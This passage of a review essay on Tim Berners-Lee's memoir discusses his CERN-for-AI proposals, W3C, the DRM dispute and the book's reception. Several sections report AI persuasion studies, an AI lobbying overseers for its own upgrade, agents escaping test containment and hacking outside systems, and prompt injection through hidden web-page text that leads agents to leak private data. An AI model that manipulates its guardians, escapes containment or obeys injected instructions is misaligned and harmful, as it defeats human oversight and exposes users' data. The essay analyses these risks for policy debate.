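The debaters included four world champions. Most of them returned for a rematch after about eight hours of coaching on the AI that had beaten them, and lost again. The AI's lead disappeared only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It normally wrote 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and people were largely unable to tell them apart. That comes close to manipulation, even though the researchers had asked the AI to persuade by giving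 information.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional canvasser. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect a difference in donations. The AI's effect on opinion in the political conversations also faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

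Everyone in those experiments had agreed to have a conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a chatbot that had to wait for a relevant subject to come up. They paid 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday purposes. After four weeks, some participants got a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally. The rest kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved people by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote, too little to distinguish from zero, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to give the chatbot more opportunities, 40% of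 the covert group never had a conversation that mentioned basic income.

An AI can out-argue experts, but it first has to get people's attention. A public relations department can seek attention unprompted, by buying advertising and calling journalists, but few people will give an advertisement fourteen minutes. Manipulating the public therefore looks harder than Berners-Lee's first step suggests.

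Attention would be less of an obstacle in the last step, because an AI that wanted an upgrade would need to convince only a few directors or engineers, who would probably talk to it at length as part of their jobs. But they would also know more than the volunteers and have better reasons to be suspicious. Researchers chose the AI's side in both studies, so the results don't show whether an AI would start campaigning for itself.

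Berners-Lee's imagined AI has to ask for its upgrade, which gives somebody a chance to refuse. An AI that already did the company's research might not need to ask anyone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wants speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement.

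Berners-Lee's remedy is containment, which means limiting a powerful AI so that it cannot gain influence or resources. He remarked to Lucas that Isaac Asimov, whose fictional robots obeyed built-in laws, had failed to anticipate an AI that nobody could force to follow deterministic rules. If built-in rules won't work, the limits have to come from outside the AI. External limits can also fail. In 2026, AI agents escaped test environments meant to contain them, and Anthropic paused some of its training after agents hacked outside systems, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026).

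A contained AI also has to communicate with someone to be useful, so the people guarding it are the ones it could most easily persuade. The debating experiment suggests making it write briefly and slowly as a simple precaution, though even under those limits the AI in the experiment was as persuasive as the coached debaters.

### Three versions of the proposal

Berners-Lee doesn't believe that companies or nations can contain AI while they are racing each other. He wants a CERN for AI, but he has given different accounts of what it would do at different times.

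In The Guardian in September 2025, Berners-Lee called for a not-for-profit body "driving forward international AI research". He argued that CERN had let him share the web for no commercial reward, and that he finds it hard to imagine a big tech company doing the same. Such a body would presumably make its discoveries available to everyone. He didn't say whether it would build its own large models or who would fund it.

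The publisher's article describes a neutral institution for AI safety, where leading researchers would build guardrails and keep the goals of increasingly powerful systems aligned with humanity's. The institution would apparently work on systems that others build. Berners-Lee does not say how its researchers would get access to those systems, or whether companies would have to adopt the guardrails.

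By January 2026 Berners-Lee had a much more ambitious idea. PC Gamer's *'We can fix the internet' says Tim Berners-Lee* quotes him telling The Guardian that he wants top scientists to "come together and see whether they can make a super intelligence". If they succeeded, they would contain it so that it couldn't "just go out and persuade people to let it run the world". Otherwise, he said, he couldn't see how the scientific community would get to examine the AI and decide whether it was safe. He didn't explain what the scientists would do with a contained superintelligence, who could release it, or what would stop a company from building an uncontained one.

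The last of these is a serious omission, because a carefully contained superintelligence protects nobody from an uncontained one elsewhere. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis addressed this problem in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) by proposing a single, highly secure international laboratory and a moratorium on advanced AI development everywhere else. The moratorium makes the idea coherent, but they expressly left aside whether it was politically feasible.

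The safety institution also has a published counterpart, the "AI Safety Project" that Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues, including Bengio, described in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023). The project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models. They noted that it might draw safety researchers away from the companies that build AI, and that those companies might be reluctant to share their models.

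### How well CERN fits as a model

CERN's member states share costs of more than a billion Swiss francs a year. The largest technology companies each spend tens of billions of dollars a year, much of it on data centres. A safety institution could do much useful work on a budget like CERN's, but a laboratory that hoped to build a superintelligence before the companies did would need far more. It would also have to keep spending, because AI chips become outdated within a few years, whereas physicists can use an accelerator for decades. The laboratory would be buying those chips from the same suppliers as its competitors.

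CERN has had almost no commercial competitors. No company wanted to build a Large Hadron Collider, so CERN never had to outbid one for physicists. In AI, the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as Amodei writes in a passage that StanislavKrym quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Governments could easily spend longer than that negotiating where to build a CERN for AI.

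Secrecy is an even bigger problem for the containment laboratory. Berners-Lee's case for copying CERN depends on the openness that CERN's founding Convention requires, but nobody could publish a superintelligence and contain it at the same time. In the same passage, Amodei says that Anthropic delayed its next model partly to improve security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. A laboratory protecting a superintelligence would need guards and vetted staff, and would probably resemble a weapons laboratory more than CERN, where Berners-Lee built the web.

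The Convention also keeps CERN out of military work, which would be hard to arrange for AI. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that countries increasingly see developing the most capable systems as vital to their security. A government that thinks this way would be reluctant to share its best researchers with a rival.

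Browne (2026), a former British defence secretary, is more hopeful about cooperation. He argues in a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute that no state has an interest in anyone developing a technology that no one can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree. However, he wants them to agree to prohibit superintelligence, while Berners-Lee wants the world's best scientists to try to build it.

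The comparison with CERN works best for the safety institution. It could publish most of its findings, it wouldn't have to outspend the companies, and rival governments would lose little by sharing a method for detecting dangerous behaviour.

PC Gamer found it ironic that the January proposal would put AI under much closer control, given that Berners-Lee wants to decentralise the web. Altman and Brockman take the view one might have expected from Berners-Lee, that competition gives people choice and helps prevent power from becoming concentrated. Hackenburg and colleagues add a reason to worry about any single supplier. Whoever controls a highly persuasive AI can decide which positions it argues for, and so gains influence even if everyone has equal access to it. This concern would also apply to an international laboratory.

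The best reply on Berners-Lee's behalf is that he objects to unaccountable owners and has never objected to central institutions as such. The web spread power widely even though it came out of one laboratory and relied on one standards consortium, because neither tried to own it. Member states could forbid an AI laboratory to make a profit and open it to outside inspection. A few companies already dominate AI, so rejecting the laboratory wouldn't create a world of small independent developers.

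This is convincing for research that the laboratory gives away, but less so for a superintelligence that it keeps, because whoever controlled access to the superintelligence would have a kind of power that nobody at CERN or W3C ever had. Governments would have to agree on who could vote, who had a veto and who could inspect the laboratory, and Berners-Lee has not suggested how.

### Standards for agents and limits on models

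Berners-Lee complained in the New Vision interview that AI has nothing like W3C. Four months later, in October 2026, the consortium offered to take on part of that role. Le Hegaret wrote that W3C needed to become the place where AI companies and the web community discuss agents and develop standards for them. His proposed next steps include requirements for agents, alongside requirements for users, and work by W3C's security and privacy groups.

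An attacker can hide instructions in the ordinary text of a web page. An AI agent that reads the page while it has access to someone's private data may follow the instructions and send the data to the attacker. Browsers already have rules to stop one site from reading a person's data on another, but agents can undermine these protections. Common standards could help to restore them.

W3C's plans cover how agents behave on the web, but not how companies train models or how powerful those models become. Its consensus method would also be a poor fit for those questions. Companies gain from adopting a shared web standard because their products then work with everyone else's, but a company that accepts a limit on its models falls behind any rival that ignores it, so somebody has to check compliance.

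On 30 November 2026 the heads of two leading AI companies published proposals for such limits. Amodei outlined legislation covering risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the development of the most advanced models. He rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and Landymore reports that the company will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones.

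Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability, and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Their proposal is more technical than Berners-Lee's but leaves out much the same details. OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", which gives it a good reason to want its rivals to follow the same rules.

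Both proposals would leave companies to build the most powerful systems, while Berners-Lee's January proposal would have scientists attempt it in an international laboratory. Amodei's embedded evaluators would still achieve part of what Berners-Lee wanted. They are outside assessors with employee-like access, so they could examine an AI and judge whether it was safe without a new CERN. Anthropic has already begun working with some, but it invited them voluntarily, and evaluators who depend on a company's invitation are in a weak position to give it bad news.

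Berners-Lee's strongest point against both companies is that the solution has to be international. Amodei does want the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Amodei relies too much on what one country can do. He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

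If Lifland is right, no national law will be enough. But countries could agree to slow down without building a superintelligence together. They would need inspectors whom both American and Chinese companies would let in, and the neutral safety institution in Berners-Lee's article could employ them.

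## How reviewers received the book

Most reviewers read *This Is for Everyone* as a history of the web and liked it best as one. They said little about containing a superintelligence. Publishers Weekly reviewed the book in July 2025, seven weeks before publication, and found that the account of the web's conception "captivates" while the forecast "underwhelms". Many later reviewers also preferred the history to the forecast, though they disagreed about how badly the forecast fails. The review aggregator Book Marks rated the response "mixed" based on five reviews, according to the bookseller Tertulia.

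### The history and its corrections

Tony Lee, a science-fiction reviewer who gave the book five stars, thought it "most effective as a modern-history". Andrew Oliver, who has been active in web technology since the web's early days, enjoyed learning that the web, which now seems inevitable, had gone through "several existential crises". Shears thought nobody was better qualified than Berners-Lee to describe what the web was meant for.

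Brian Carpenter, who worked with Berners-Lee at CERN in 1980 and later led the group that connected the laboratory to the internet, liked the book too, but he found a lot of mistakes. *This Review is for Everyone* (2026), posted on his University of Auckland page, lists them by page number. The book describes him as blond, but his hair was brown in 1980. It is also unclear about what happened to the floppy disk that held Enquire, the hypertext program Berners-Lee wrote that year. Carpenter had already explained in his 2013 memoir that the disk sat in his desk drawer until his group ran out of spare disks and overwrote it.

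Carpenter's more important corrections concern W3C, which Berners-Lee holds up as what AI lacks. Carpenter says the book implies that HTTP is a W3C standard, when it belongs to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a looser group of volunteers. The book also treats WebRTC, which lets browsers make live video calls, as W3C's work, though the two bodies developed it together. Both mistakes make W3C look more important than it was. Carpenter has a personal stake in some of his corrections. The book credits a colleague, Ben Segal, with persuading CERN to adopt the internet's protocols, but Carpenter says he made that decision himself. Readers can look up who publishes the HTTP standard, but on the CERN decision they have to weigh one man's memory against another's.

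Terence Eden (2026), in *Book Review*, enjoyed Berners-Lee's rage at the "unscrupulous operators" who turned web addresses into investments. Carpenter finds the book's treatment of domain names superficial because it leaves out the politics. He blames the Clinton administration, and above all its adviser Ira Magaziner, for privatising the system and so applying free-market principles to the internet. He thinks all the troubles in the later chapters followed from that. That is a lot to blame on domain names, since a company needs only one to run an addictive feed. But Carpenter does identify a policy that a government could reverse, which blaming "unscrupulous operators" does not.

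The book says Berners-Lee moved to MIT because the web was outgrowing CERN and would distract a physics laboratory. Shears pointed out that earlier histories imply some rivalry between institutions, which he glosses over. Carpenter supplies an example. In December 1994 officials met in Brussels to discuss how the American government and the European Commission would jointly fund W3C. Carpenter ran into CERN's delegation at the airport afterwards, and all of them except perhaps Berners-Lee were in mild shock. As they understood the proposal, CERN would pass European money to an organisation based almost entirely in Massachusetts, which Carpenter calls "de facto money laundering". CERN ended up as an ordinary member of W3C, and the French research institute INRIA took on the European role. Carpenter's account of the meeting is second-hand, but it makes W3C's founding look much less harmonious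 than it does in the book.

In *How the Web Was Lost*, a favourable essay in the New York Review of Books in November 2025, Gleick wrote that Berners-Lee's big idea "boiled down to a single word: links". In *thinking historically*, a post to an academic mailing list, McCarty (2025) objected that Gleick had left out Vannevar Bush and Ted Nelson, who had imagined linked documents decades earlier. Carpenter adds that Britain's National Physical Laboratory seems to have had hyperlinks on a distributed system in the early 1970s.

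### The missing fight over copy protection

In his profile on Portside, Julian Lucas noted the book's most serious omission. In 2012 Netflix and several other W3C members proposed a standard to protect streaming video from piracy by letting a browser play a film while blocking the viewer's access to the underlying file. This is a form of digital rights management (DRM), which uses technical locks to enforce copyright. Open-web campaigners had long opposed DRM, partly because they disliked copyright and partly because they thought people should control their own computers.

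The Free Software Foundation started a petition called "Stop the Hollyweb". Campaigners warned that restrictions on video might lead browsers to stop people from viewing a page's source code, downloading files or even copying and pasting text. The argument grew more bitter when Hollywood's trade association joined W3C in 2014. Cory Doctorow, a science-fiction writer who represented the Electronic Frontier Foundation at the consortium, led the opposition. He argued that DRM would make the web less accessible to disabled people and create security flaws. He also argued that browsers would depend on encryption modules sold by Microsoft and Google, and that users who bypassed the DRM could face felony charges.

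By 2016 protesters in Guy Fawkes masks were chanting outside W3C's offices at MIT. The members were deadlocked, and Berners-Lee used his authority as director to approve the DRM standard. Lucas reports that Berners-Lee shared the campaigners' dislike of DRM but feared that without it the streaming companies would move to closed apps. He wrote that "People like to watch Netflix" and compared the consortium to King Canute, who could not hold back the tide.

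This was a reasonable argument. A Netflix app would have had copy protection anyway, so a refusal by W3C would have kept copy protection out of the browser without removing it from the films. But under the standard, anyone making a new browser would need a module from a large competitor to play those films. Berners-Lee objects to that kind of dependence elsewhere. When he described to Lucas how Solid could replace Facebook and Instagram, he said "we don't need to ask for permission".

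Berners-Lee's decision in the DRM fight matters to a book about openness because openness can mean that people can reach everything through one web, or that anyone can build for the web without permission. CERN achieved both when it gave away the software in 1993. In the DRM fight, Berners-Lee had to choose between them, and he chose to keep Netflix on the web. Anyone who wants a body like W3C for AI would also want to know that W3C failed to reach consensus and Berners-Lee made the decision himself.

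Lucas calls the battle "conspicuously absent from his memoir". Berners-Lee told him that it was "a rotten time" and that people W3C had counted on as friends began to see it as the enemy. That may explain why he left the battle out. Shears, Eden, Oliver and Carpenter don't mention the omission, although Doctorow's ideas come up often in discussion of the book. Joanna Kavenna's January 2026 TLS review, *Three assessments of the online world*, opens with "enshittification", Doctorow's word for how platforms decay, and Carpenter uses the word too. Doctorow still admires Berners-Lee, who he says "passed up ten fortunes" to serve the public.

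### The writing

John Arlidge's review in The Times, published on 24 September 2025, was the harshest. He complained that the book lacked structure and momentum and left out far too much, and he thought the prose was bad enough to "shame ChatGPT".

Oliver and Eden both found three parts in the book: Berners-Lee's life, a history of the web and a campaign for personal data. Oliver described their order as largely chronological. Eden liked each part but thought they felt "a little disjointed" together and would rather have read three separate books. He expected committed geeks to skip the domestic stories and ordinary readers to be baffled by deepfakes and Mastodon, a social network that runs on many independent servers.

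Arlidge's criticism of the prose has more support from other reviewers. Good Reading, an Australian magazine, gave the book four out of five but said it "isn't particularly engaging or lively". Shears called it "an easy read" but warned readers not to expect much insight into the people in it, including the author. Eden noted that Berners-Lee covers his divorces in half a sentence.

Reviewers often praise Berners-Lee's personality as a narrator. Naomi Alderman, in The Observer, found it "charming, clever, self-effacing". John Thornhill of the Financial Times called the book "chirpy". Becca Rothfeld of The Washington Post, in a review excerpted on the website beSpacific, described him as so affable and avuncular a narrator "that I am almost tempted to believe him". The promotional extract on Tertulia's page includes her description of him as affable but omits her doubt about believing him.

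Much of the other praise has also come through people selling the book. Macmillan says on its own page that Waterstones, The Observer and the Financial Times each chose it as a book of the year, and that it was an "instant Sunday Times bestseller", but gives no sales figures there. The selections still show approval, and two came from newspapers whose reviewers had liked the book. The celebrity endorsements are weaker evidence of approval. Al Gore, who gave one, appears in the book's index. Another came from Ruth Porat, president of Alphabet and Google, although Berners-Lee has complained about Google's dominance of search. Berners-Lee announced the paperback himself on 3 September 2026.

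### Whether the optimism is naive

Arlidge's review had a subheading that described the memoir as "naively optimistic" and criticized "the inventor of the internet" for "hopey-changey platitudes", though Berners-Lee invented the web, not the internet. Shears was much gentler, calling him "perhaps still a little naïve" for believing that everyone's values will align this time.

Other reviewers thought Berners-Lee had earned his optimism, or at least that he saw the dangers. Alderman called him "clear-eyed". *This is for everyone*, the summary on the economist Ladislau Dowbor's website, describes him as optimistic but not naive. It quotes a passage (p. 179) in which he compares the web to giving everyone a printing press and a television station with no oversight, and says he had read enough history to understand how destabilising this might be. However, he wrote this with decades of hindsight,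 and Shears got the impression that the darker side of human nature had surprised him.

Rothfeld credits Berners-Lee with being explicit that social conditions shape how people use technology, whereas she writes that technology books usually avoid politics and treat new inventions as a cure for everything. She quotes his remark that the open web "did not arrive like magic" and took political wrangling. Eden picks out a similar passage, in which Berners-Lee says that releasing new technology isn't enough and that people have to keep fighting for human rights.

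The charge of naivety is unfair if it means that Berners-Lee ignores danger or politics, but it is fairer about his remedy. Thornhill calls the plan to restore data sovereignty "an ingenious road map", but other sympathetic readers doubt that anyone will follow it. Eden loves the idea of Solid but thinks most people "just don't care that much", and he sees no sign that businesses want it. Carpenter has no idea whether the data wallet will succeed. He writes that its success would go against the selfish interest of all the big companies that have made the web worse, and that these companies have learned how to lobby. Alex Zarifis's article in The Conversation, *Tim Berners-Lee wants everyone to own their own data*, calls the book important but warns that the plan will fail unless governments and consumers back it.

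Lucas asked Berners-Lee in person whether anyone could restrain monopolies without government intervention. Berners-Lee "bristled" and said, among other things, that "public outcry" would protect net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally. According to Lucas, the Trump administration had already abolished it. Lucas found the book's closing vision moving but hard to reconcile with the state of the web.

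Two of the literary reviews had headlines gloomier than Berners-Lee's own outlook. Bryan Appleyard's in Literary Review was titled "Tangled Web", and Gleick's was subtitled "The Internet was not meant to suck". Gleick writes that things turned out nothing like Berners-Lee's early hopes, "yet he remains an optimist by nature".

### The AI chapters and the pitch for Solid

Oliver doesn't mention AI. Shears gives it a few words in a list of the author's concerns and hopes, Publishers Weekly gives it one sentence, and Eden gives it a short paragraph. Neither they nor Carpenter discuss the CERN for AI that Berners-Lee was proposing in articles. The brief coverage is roughly in proportion to the space the book gives AI, but it means reviewers hardly tested his thinking on AI.

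Publishers Weekly made the sharpest criticism, calling Berners-Lee "bullish on AI" and saying he failed to support his assertion that AI could analyse people's data to help them understand who they really are. The objection is a good one, because people have less reason to give an agent like Charlie their most private records if it can only recommend shoes. Rothfeld, by contrast, was relieved to find none of the usual "uncritical fetishization of AI". The two judgements are compatible, because Berners-Lee expects a great deal from AI but thinks the results depend on whom it works for.

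Eden found the thoughts on AI interesting but felt they might belong in a different book, since memoirs are not usually about the future. Rob Miles, who has heard Berners-Lee speak, most liked the beginning and the end, where Berners-Lee puts AI "into a web context", and the chapters in between left him a bit depressed. Carpenter called the discussion of AI that surpasses human intelligence "very important". He expects AI to overtake people very soon and writes that an attack by AI on behalf of "selfish capitalism" would not be a good future.

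Several reviewers felt that Berners-Lee was selling them something. Publishers Weekly said he "pushes at great length" a scheme that sounds "fuzzy and dull". Eden wrote that the book seemed at times to be "mostly a pitch document" for Solid. That isn't necessarily a pitch for Inrupt, and Eden objected mainly because he had expected a memoir. Oliver, however, wrote that the last part promotes "a commercial offering" and feels like "a low-key advertisement", which he considered the only blemish on the book's tone. He still recommended buying it as a gift, especially for people interested in the web's technical origins and its future.
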